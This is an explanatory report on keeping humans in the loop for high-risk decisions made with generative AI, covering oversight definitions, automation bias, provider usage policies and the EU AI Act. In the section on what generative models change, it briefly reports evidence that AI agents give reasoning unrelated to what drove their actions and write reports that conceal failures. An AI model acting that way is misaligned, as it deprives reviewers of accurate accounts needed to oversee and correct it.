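# Human Approval of High-Risk Decisions Made with Generative AI

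## What it means to keep a person in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose approval is required before a decision takes effect, even when a machine has done much of the work behind it. Many organisations now promise that someone with authority will give final approval when they use generative AI (models that produce text and other content on request) to draft or recommend decisions about medical treatment, credit, jobs, public benefits and the use of force.

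The phrase "human in the loop" is older than generative AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop had to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person had to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person supplied labels and corrections from which a model could learn. This last meaning has little to do with approving decisions, but it is still common in technical writing, so an article about "human-in-the-loop systems" may only be about workers labelling photographs.

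In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a rehabilitation facility asks a patient's health insurer to pay for ten more days of the patient's stay. A generative model reads the patient's file and drafts a recommendation to pay or refuse, with a page of reasons. A clinician at the insurer reads the draft and signs it. In this report, the clinician is the reviewer, and an override is any change to or rejection of the model's recommendation. The company that developed the model is the provider, and the insurer, which uses it to make decisions, is the deployer.

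Insurers call this kind of advance decision prior authorization, and AI already plays a part in it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (KFF, 2026), a brief from an American health policy organisation, describes the growing use of AI to review claims. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, is testing AI to preapprove several services. Medicare officials argue that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients complain of red tape. Refusal rates ranged from 2% to 25% across insurers in 2025, according to a KFF analysis reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Differences in patients and services may explain some of that range, and the range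 alone does not measure AI's effect.

### What happens if the person does nothing?

People use "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" loosely, but the terms differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the model's output takes effect only after a person approves it. The recommendation about the ten days, for example, sits in a queue until the clinician signs. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect by default, but a person is watching and can stop it. The insurer might give its clinicians until six o'clock to object to the day's drafts and then send out the rest. With the human out of the loop, the output takes effect and nobody is in a position to stop it.

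*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) formally defines the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. Under its definitions, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

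Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Weapons with a human in the loop select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those with a human on the loop can do so under an operator able to override them, and those with a human out of the loop need no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) added that some weapons technically have a human on the loop, but with supervision so limited that the human is effectively out of it. A clinician with two thousand AI-generated drafts to check before six o'clock would be in much the same position.

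Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate even when it has become routine, because the decision cannot take effect without it. But a clinician who signs everything unread provides no real oversight, and they argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. So knowing that an insurer keeps a human in the loop tells us that a clinician must sign before a decision takes effect, but not whether the clinician's review is useful or whether the signature would satisfy a court.

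Three further points tend to get lost when organisations describe their arrangements.

First, requiring a clinician's signature protects the patient against a hasty refusal, but it also delays good decisions. If no clinician signs, the insurer does not pay for the ten days, and the patient may have to go home.

Second, whether a person is in the loop depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. An insurer could likewise let the model approve requests by itself and send only the proposed refusals to a clinician. A public statement that "a clinician reviews our decisions" would then be only partly true, because the clinician would be in the loop only for refusals.

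Third, it matters when a person reviews the decision. Baum and Laux also treat people who review a system's past decisions as on the loop, since they can correct its future behavior. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. Such review can improve a system considerably, but it comes too late for a patient who was sent a refusal last month, for whom the decision had no human in the loop.

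Organisations seem to regard human approval as a starting point. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a shift towards humans on the loop as confidence grows. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, looked forward to being able to "incrementally release the human."

### The stages of a decision

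A signature comes near the end of a decision, and a model may have shaped a good deal before then. The standard way to see how much is to split the decision into stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the insurer, the two ends of the range might look like this:

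| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The clinician reads the whole file | The model searches the file and extracts some passages |
| Analysing it | The clinician judges how well the patient is recovering | The model summarises the recovery and predicts its course |
| Choosing | The clinician decides, perhaps from a list of options | The model recommends one answer |
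| Acting | The clinician writes and sends the letter | Software sends the letter and updates the claim |

Parasuraman and colleagues combine the stages with a ten-level scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. The step from level five to level six matters most here. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the scale presents this as one more increment, although it is the point at which the computer no longer needs the person's approval to act. The clinician's screen might look almost identical at both levels. The main difference would be that, at level six, the software would act at six o'clock unless the clinician had vetoed its suggestion.

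"The clinician makes the final decision" can be an accurate description even when the model did the first two stages alone and the clinician was involved only in the third. Suppose the physiotherapist noted on Tuesday that the patient fell on the stairs, and the model's summary omits it. A clinician who reads only the summary has full authority over the decision but no way of knowing about the fall, which should change that decision.

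Baum and Laux test for this kind of dependence by asking whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram on which software has flagged some areas passes easily, because the radiologist can examine the image itself. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display does not. An insurer's clinician could be close to either. A clinician who has the file and time to read it can form a separate view of the patient, but one who has only the draft gets their picture of the patient largely from the model, even when they disagree with it.

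Splitting up decisions in this way also guards against the common habit of describing a prediction as if it were a decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. "This patient will probably be able to go home in four days" is a prediction, and it doesn't lead to a decision about payment until someone adds a rule about what the insurer should cover.

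### What generative models change

Most of these ideas predate generative AI. They come from work on machines that controlled physical processes and, later, on software that produced scores. An older tool might have given the clinician a single number to assess, such as the predicted length of the patient's stay, which the insurer could later compare with the actual length.

A generative model produces a page of prose instead. Mitchell and colleagues note that such open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check it against, and that it may contain hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact. A draft about the ten days might make fifteen claims about the patient and get fourteen right, but say the patient walks unaided when the nurse's note mentions a frame. To catch the error, the clinician has to go back to the file, which is the work the draft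 was supposed to save.

Generative AI also writes fluently, and readers tend to take fluency as a sign of quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users mistook the polished style of ChatGPT's responses, or the presence of citations, for evidence of accuracy. A model's mistakes are usually written as confidently as the rest of its output, so the reader doesn't get the warning that a tired colleague's badly written note would give.

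A clinician given only a score had to work out a justification for refusing the ten days, but a generative model supplies one that is ready to sign. This helps a reviewer, who can check a stated reason against the file but not an unexplained number. However, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that AI agents sometimes give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. A clinician who finds the explanation convincing has learned that a case for refusal exists, and should be careful about concluding more than that.

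An agent is a generative model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, such as a search function or a claims database. The insurer's agent might request missing records from the facility, look up the patient's coverage, draft the letter and enter the result in the claims system. This takes the model well into the fourth stage, acting, and creates more points at which a person could be involved. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains, a person may approve an agent's plan, confirm a single transaction, watch the agent work or inspect the finished product, and will see different information in each position. Someone who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake the agent later makes in carrying it out. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve the plan "Check the patient's coverage, then draft the letter," and the agent could then look up last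 year's policy.

Asking for approval at every step does not solve this either. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced software developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Much of this evidence comes from programming, where people have used agents most, and some of it is developers' own accounts. It applies less directly to a clinician who signs one document per patient, but becomes more relevant as the insurer hands more of the steps to an agent.

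### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. Researchers usually distinguish errors of commission, such as a clinician signing a refusal the model recommended when a physiotherapist's note plainly contradicts it, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the model did not flag it.

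The second half of the definition matters because a reviewer can agree with a model often without being biased. If the model is right for 98 of 100 patients, a careful clinician will agree with it about 98 times and one who signs without reading will agree all 100 times, so their approval rates would be almost the same. Measuring how strong the bias is among real reviewers requires experiments.

The classic argument that even skilled, conscientious reviewers are subject to automation bias comes from Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where operators had moved from controlling a process by hand to watching a machine control it. Bainbridge observed that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with the remaining tasks, above all dealing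 with situations in which something has gone wrong.

Those situations demand more skill than usual, but the operator now has less, because manual skills and knowledge both deteriorate without use. Operators also gain this sort of knowledge only by doing the work and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

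Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A deeper problem is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

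If the insurer's model handles routine requests by itself, the clinician receives only the unusual ones, such as a patient with two conditions that interact or a file whose notes contradict each other. After a few years, the clinician will have assessed very few ordinary recoveries to compare the unusual ones with. A newly hired clinician may never have assessed any. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their human operators.

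The argument applies only in part. Bainbridge was mostly concerned with people who had to take control within minutes or seconds, and thought that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A decision about ten days of rehabilitation can usually wait an hour. A clinician who must sign every draft also has something to do in every case, unlike an operator watching a steady dial. But the remark about logs suggests that this does not guarantee attention.

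But employers can create time pressure where the task has none. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that the American insurer Cigna tracked how many minutes its staff doctors spent on each decision about whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled catching errors in files that nurses had prepared, including wrong names and wrong body parts. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy, and the request would have failed if Day had not corrected it. Day said managers did not want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster. This is one doctor's account, and the files were prepared by nurses, not a model, but a clinician who checks a model's drafts under a time target would face the same choice between reading the file and meeting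 the target.

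## Which decisions count as high-risk, and where assistance becomes decision

A reviewer with a time target can read only a limited number of files, so an organisation that promises human approval has to choose which decisions get it. In an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Dinstein and Kim suggest looking for the points at which AI makes decisions with financial, legal or health consequences. They think a customer-service chatbot that tells someone where to find a form needs only periodic checks, while one that approves a reimbursement may need a human in the loop. They also warn against adding people everywhere, because someone who keeps intervening in an automatic task with objective criteria, such as removing noise from photographs, is likely to introduce errors.

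Many decisions are harder to classify. Whether a decision counts as high-risk depends largely on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the decision affects the person's legal rights, how many people the same mistake would affect, and whether they would have a real chance to appeal. Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the European Commission to consider similar factors before it adds to the Act's list of high-risk uses.

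These criteria can rank the same errors differently. Suppose a model at a benefits office misreads a rule and underpays 200,000 households by €6 a month. No household suffers serious harm, and the office can repay everyone once it notices. Now suppose a hospital's model wrongly recommends withdrawing treatment from one patient, who may die. The benefits error affects far more people, but the hospital error is much more severe and could be irreversible.

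Whether a decision can be appealed is an equally awkward test of risk. A parking fine affects someone's legal rights and usually comes with a formal appeal, but little is at stake. A slightly worse mortgage rate may cost the borrower thousands over 25 years and leave them with nothing to appeal against. An appeal reduces the risk only if it can succeed before the harm is done. The rehabilitation patient whose insurer refuses ten more days could win an appeal six weeks later, long after going home.

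There is no agreed formula for combining these factors. Severity and irreversibility are probably the best reasons to require approval of each decision, because no later correction will help the hospital patient. A large number of cases is a better reason to test the whole system, because a clerk approving the benefit payments one at a time could easily miss a €6 error in each.

### What the providers require

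Most organisations start from lists of sensitive areas rather than weighing these criteria afresh for each decision. Two of the most influential lists are in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed thirteen areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance and medicine. *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, lists nearly the same areas and keeps the prohibition, but changes its scope in three ways.

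The new text refers to high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps. An agent that files someone's visa application doesn't decide whether the person gets a visa, but a wrong date on the form could lead to a refusal, and the rule now plainly covers the filing. The words "such as" now introduce the list of areas, so it is no longer closed. The text also adds a requirement that the action materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests, which may narrow the rule a little. For example, a person probably doesn't need to review an agent's booking of a routine check-up, even though it falls within medicine.

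OpenAI describes the revision of its high-stakes rules as a clarification, and some of it was already in its rules for agents. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. OpenAI still does not define human review. Its policy does not generally require the reviewer to have any particular expertise, although a separate rule requires appropriate involvement by a licensed professional when a customer builds or offers a tool that gives others advice that legally requires a licence.

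Anthropic's rules are more detailed and have changed more. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced requirements for high-risk uses, which then included healthcare decisions and legal guidance. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs from 15 September 2025, excluding dealings between businesses. That limit no longer applies, though many descriptions of the policy still mention it. The *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies the requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

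Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, and *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, reports the company's position that the duties are the same as before. But the change looks like more than a clarification for an employer that ranks applicants internally and never shows them the model's output. Last year, such an employer could have argued that its use was not consumer-facing, but it can no longer make that argument.

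Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review each high-risk recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone relies on it as advice or carries it out.

A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. That person remains responsible for the result, and the individual it affects must be told that AI was involved.

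In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) counts seven broad categories of high-risk use in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and eleven named areas in the new one. The areas include medicine, credit and immigration status, and the policy specifies what each covers. Employment, for example, covers ranking candidates and changing workers' shifts. Insurance covers prior authorization, so Anthropic requires the clinician's sign-off on the draft about the ten days. Rijo notes that the 2025 version required human review of automatically generated news and media content, but the new one has dropped it from the high-risk list.

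The policy's exception for favourable recommendations bears on the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Where the law permits, Anthropic lets a customer act without prior review on some recommendations that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. If a clinician orders ten days of care and the model recommends all ten, the insurer can approve them at once. If the model recommends seven, a person must review the case, because a partial approval does not count as wholly favourable. The exception spares patients a delay but does not catch overpayments, which cost the insurer and eventually whoever funds it.

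The second applies when a model controls equipment that could injure someone and nobody approves its commands. Anthropic then requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time, as well as safety limits that work independently of the model. This is a human on the loop, presumably because nobody could approve every movement of a robot arm. The result is odd in medicine, where a model that recommends a new drug dose needs a reviewer beforehand, but one that adjusts the dose through a pump may, on one reading, need only a person able to stop it.

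These are conditions of access, and a patient or job applicant cannot ordinarily enforce them. The main penalty for a customer who breaks them is losing access to the model. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation and can now act when it suspects one.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their intended use, and these duties fall on both providers and deployers. Annex III lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk. They fall into eight areas, according to HumanXAI (2026): education and training, jobs and worker management, essential public and private services, critical infrastructure, biometrics, policing, the justice system, and migration and borders.

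The areas in Annex III are broader than the uses listed within them. For insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. It does not list a private insurer's decision about whether to pay for a particular patient's care, though Anthropic's policy does. Many medical systems are classed as high-risk separately, as products or safety components under EU product law.

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must meet one of four conditions:

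- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it would otherwise be exempt. This matters for recruitment and credit, where assessing individuals is usually the whole purpose.

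The European Commission explained how it interprets these conditions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter, although human involvement can be a sign that an exemption applies. A tool that organises CV information for recruiters to search may be exempt. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. The draft is not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for a final version.

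These high-risk duties do not yet apply to Annex III systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties did not change, including the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Until then, an employer in the EU that uses a model to sort applicants must look mainly to its provider's terms and to other law, such as the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

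The three sets of rules treat the same decision quite differently:

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Human review | Review by a qualified person | High-risk |
| Approving an insurance request in full | Human review, with no stated exception for good news | No prior review, if a clinician ordered the care | Not named for private insurers |
| Recommending shares to an individual | A licensed professional's involvement, if the advice requires a licence | Review by a qualified person | Not listed |
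| Suggesting whom the police should arrest | OpenAI's approval and human review | Prohibited | High-risk or prohibited, depending on the method |
| Choosing a target for a military strike | OpenAI's approval and human judgement over the use of force | Prohibited | Outside the Act |

Anthropic may vary the restrictions in the last two rows by contract with some government customers. These restrictions show that human approval is only one possible response to high risk. Anthropic's standard terms do not let a police force use its model to suggest an arrest even if an experienced officer reviews every suggestion.

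### Where assistance becomes decision

All these rules also depend on whether a model makes the decision or only helps a person make it. They require a reviewer in the first case and may require nothing in the second. Deployers therefore have a reason to describe their models as helpers, and can easily do so. A more reliable test than the deployer's description is to ask whether a different output from the model, with everything else the same, would change the result for the person affected without anyone having had a fair opportunity to prevent it.

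If an employer receives 1,000 applications, a model might reject 960 and leave recruiters to choose one person from the remaining 40. No person would have considered the 960, though the employer could truthfully say that people make all its hiring decisions. A different output would have put some of those applicants in front of a recruiter, so the model made the decision in their cases. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both cover this, and the Article 6(3) exemption is unlikely to help an employer whose model profiles each applicant.

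Anthropic does not count a decision as high-risk if the model only applies a fixed rule, such as one the employer wrote, and exercises no judgement about the individual. This exclusion would cover rejecting every applicant who left the nursing licence box empty, but not rejecting those whose CVs lack "relevant experience", because the model has to work out what is relevant and may do so differently for two similar nurses.

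The employer also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, so that one extracts facts from the CVs, another scores them and a third sends the rejections. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* explains that breaking a system into modules does not avoid the classification, and that companies must assess multi-agent systems from end to end.

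A model that only orders a queue can still determine outcomes, even though it rejects nobody. If a recruiter reads from the top and stops after finding enough good candidates at number 50, the applicant at number 51 is no better off than one whom the model screened out. This can happen even when someone eventually reads every file. A patient whose funding ends on Friday may have to leave the rehabilitation facility because the request was three hundredth in the queue, although no one refused it.

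Anthropic treats ranking candidates and setting priority on a medical waiting list as high-risk in themselves, but it is difficult to say how a person should review such a ranking. A recruiter has to read both applications to judge whether number 51 belongs above number 50. To judge the whole ranking, they would have to read most of the applications, which the ranking was meant to make unnecessary. Sorting by date of arrival avoids this problem because anyone can check the order. A search for applicants with a forklift licence also avoids it, provided that the tool finds them all, because the recruiter chose the criterion, whereas a ranking by "fit" leaves that choice to the model.

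Whether a model is helping with a refusal letter or recommending the refusal depends on when it writes the letter. If the clinician has read the file, decided to refuse the ten days and then asked for a letter, the model is helping. Anthropic excludes carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and the AI Act's exemption for improving completed human work rests on a similar idea. If the letter is waiting when the clinician opens the file, it is a recommendation to refuse, however it is labelled in the software. The two letters could be identical, so an auditor who saw only the letter and the signature could not tell whether the clinician had decided before the model wrote it.

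Even a letter written afterwards can alter the decision by adding a reason to it. Suppose the clinician refused because the facility had not sent a progress report, and the model, asked to explain the refusal, added that the patient could walk unaided. The outcome is the same, but the patient will now spend the appeal arguing about walking when sending the missing report would have settled the matter. Someone therefore needs to check the letter against the clinician's grounds, even though the refusal needs no second review.

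The summary is the hardest of the four cases because it can change the outcome without recommending anything, for example by leaving out the patient's fall on the stairs. Anthropic excludes internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation. The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks might seem to cover them too.

There is a good argument for the exclusion. If anything that might influence a decision counted as a decision, search engines, translations and meeting minutes would all need a qualified reviewer, and reviewers would have less time for refusals. A summary also differs from a screening tool because the clinician can still open the file, though this difference matters only if the clinician has time to do so.

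The wording of a summary can also turn it into a recommendation. "The patient walked 40 metres with a frame on Thursday" reports an entry in the file, whereas "the patient no longer meets the criteria for inpatient care" is a recommendation to refuse, even if it appears under the heading "Summary". A summary is also often used as input to another model. If a public benefits office used one model to summarise claimants' files and a second to recommend who was eligible, the office could not treat the first as merely preparatory. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft denies the exemption to any part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

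## Reasons for leaving the final decision to a person

Companies and lawmakers require human approval for many high-risk decisions, but they seldom explain why in detail. There are four main arguments for it. Reviewers catch a model's errors. The person affected deserves a hearing from someone who can understand and respond. The law has given some powers to particular office holders. And many people deciding separately are less likely than one model to repeat the same mistake everywhere. Many people also want someone to answer for a bad decision, but whether the person who approved it will have to depends on how the law divides responsibility.

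An organisation should know which argument it is relying on, because each requires something different of the approver. The clinician best able to find errors in a draft may never speak to the patient, and an official with clear legal authority may know less about a case than the clerk who prepared it.

### Catching errors

The most common argument has three premises:

- The model makes errors in decisions of this kind.
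- A reviewer will catch enough of them without spoiling too many good decisions.
- The harm this prevents outweighs the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

If all three are true, a person should approve the decision before it takes effect.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of model error that a person might correct. The output may simply be wrong. It may be reasonable for most people but wrong for this one. For example, software may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse it. Or the output may fit the data well but reproduce a bias that society wants to eliminate.

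Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud, in some cases with no person involved at any point. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. An audit later found that 93% of the fraud findings made without a person were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. This wasn't an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but such a large gap suggests that the reviewers prevented some false accusations. The 44% error rate also shows that a process with a reviewer can still be terrible.

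The premise about reviewers is harder to defend because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 claims and its model gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions will fix 20 decisions and get 19 others wrong, so 1,000 reviews produce only one more correct decision. If the model improves and gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer will fix 8 and wrongly override about 20.

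In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the reviewer prevents wrongful refusals and adds a few small overpayments, review may be worthwhile even though the total number of errors rises.

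The main objection, raised by Bainbridge, is that people are asked to check a machine that does the job better than they do. Green (2021) adds in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

A reviewer can improve a decision without being the better judge overall, provided the reviewer has information the model lacks and recognises when it matters. A doctor who knows that a patient will refuse a transfusion can correct the software's estimate, even if the software is more accurate than the doctor for most other patients. Experiments have to establish whether real reviewers use such information well, and Green thinks most of them show that they don't. The argument for leaving the final decision to a person is therefore strongest where the reviewer has a separate source of information, such as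 the patient, and weakest where the reviewer has only the model's draft.

### Being heard and given reasons

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her in error. The error came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil as perhaps the most powerful example of why people want a human to decide.

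Taylor's case is partly about accuracy, but many people would feel that an applicant deserved a hearing even if the check had been right. On this view, someone whose home, income or liberty is at stake is entitled to give their side and to receive reasons they can accept or dispute. Whoever decides must therefore understand what the applicant says, be able to change the decision because of it, and be able to explain the result. A model can't do these things, so a person must make the decision.

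Crootof and colleagues separate a strong form of this argument from a weak one. In the strong form, a human decision shows respect simply because a human made it. In the weak form, the human matters because of what they do for the applicant, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the applicant contest the decision.

The strong form is open to an objection from Huq. An official who judges an applicant in two minutes, and perhaps dislikes them, may humiliate them more than an impersonal machine would. Other people's reasoning is also hard to know, so a human decision isn't necessarily easier to understand.

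The weak form has a different problem because generative models can now do some of what it requires. A chatbot can take down an applicant's account, ask about a missing payslip and reply in plain language. But the reasons it states for a decision can differ from the real ones, so an applicant who disputes the stated reasons may be arguing about the wrong thing. Solove and Matsumi (2024) go further and argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be.

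There is some evidence that people care whether a person or an AI makes a decision. Martin and Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that a legal decision seemed less legitimate as AI's part in it grew. However, it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or by a third party. The preference may also not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may in time call for government decisions made by AI.

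Someone can accept that people have a claim to a hearing and still doubt that it must come before the decision. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose putting humans in the loop only on appeal. This could make much better use of reviewers' time. If an insurer's clinicians spend two minutes on each of 10,000 requests, they work about 333 hours and hear from no patients. If they review only appeals and 300 patients appeal, they can give each patient an hour, for a total of 300 hours, and listen properly to the people who think the model got it wrong.

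However, the people who appeal may not be the ones who most need to. Green objects that a right to review afterwards puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or be able to use it. Green adds that a remedy can take a long time. Many of the people MIDAS accused never saw the questionnaire. Appeals can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which the parents who contest low grades are mostly wealthy and mostly mistaken. If flawed human reviewers then raise the grades, more grades will be wrong than before.

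So an appeal afterwards is enough where the organisation can undo the harm and the people affected know about the decision and can realistically challenge it. It is not enough for a job applicant who never learns why they were rejected, or for a patient whose funding ends within days. An insurer could also meet most of the claim by telling the patient what the model proposes and letting them speak to a clinician before a refusal takes effect.

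That would also give the patient a hearing, which final approval alone does not guarantee, because a clinician can sign a draft without hearing from the patient.

### Powers that belong to an office

When the law gives a person the power to make a decision, that person generally can't pass it on without the law's permission. A law clerk may write better judgments than the judge, for example, but the clerk can't sentence anyone. If a model's recommendation takes effect by itself, or a judge signs it without considering it, the judge has in substance passed the power on. The same argument applies to a minister, a benefits officer or a military commander, however good the model is.

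Several legal systems reserve some decisions for people, though not always for this reason. Crootof and colleagues note that France bans automated decisions in its courts. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of AI is likely to have a high impact. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It held that a judge may not treat the score as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The court based its ruling on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but the effect is similar because a judge still has to decide.

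One objection is that a legislature can give the power to someone or something else. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. If Parliament can do this for benefits, the argument shows only who must decide until the law changes.

A constitution can limit what an ordinary statute may automate. Huq suggests that the US constitutional right to a jury, which already prevents a judge from taking over the jury's role, should also prevent a machine from doing so. The argument is useful even where a legislature is free to act, because it concerns who may choose automation. Members of Parliament have to vote in public to authorise a computer to decide, but an agency may make much the same change without consulting anyone if it buys a model and gives its staff three minutes to approve each recommendation.

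The argument is weak for most private decisions. Statutes don't usually name the person who must choose among job applicants, so an employer who uses a model isn't passing on a public power. But a legislature can require a particular kind of person to take part in a decision. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a new law in Washington State that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Where a law like this applies, the physician's approval is legally required whether or not it improves the decision.

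### One model, one mistake

Suppose a good candidate applies to five employers, and each employer's recruiter has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the recruiters judge independently, the chance that all five reject the candidate is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers instead use the same model, and it wrongly rejects one in five good candidates because it misreads something in their CVs, it will make the same mistake each time, so the chance of five rejections is 20%.

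The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but a single model concentrates them on fewer people. With separate recruiters, most good candidates are rejected once or twice and then find a job, whereas with one model, most have no trouble and a fifth are shut out altogether. The model's mistakes are also harder to notice because no other employer hires the rejected candidates and finds that they were good. Real recruiters share some prejudices, and a generative model may answer the same question differently on different days, so the true figures would lie somewhere in between.

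MIDAS shows how widely one system can spread a mistake. Michigan eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to an Associated Press report that Crootof and colleagues cite. A single clerk who misjudged fraud just as badly could hardly have accused so many people.

But variation between officials is also unfair. Two claimants with the same income and rent should get the same answer, and the one who happened to get the stricter clerk has good reason to complain. Consistency is one of the main reasons governments adopt algorithms.

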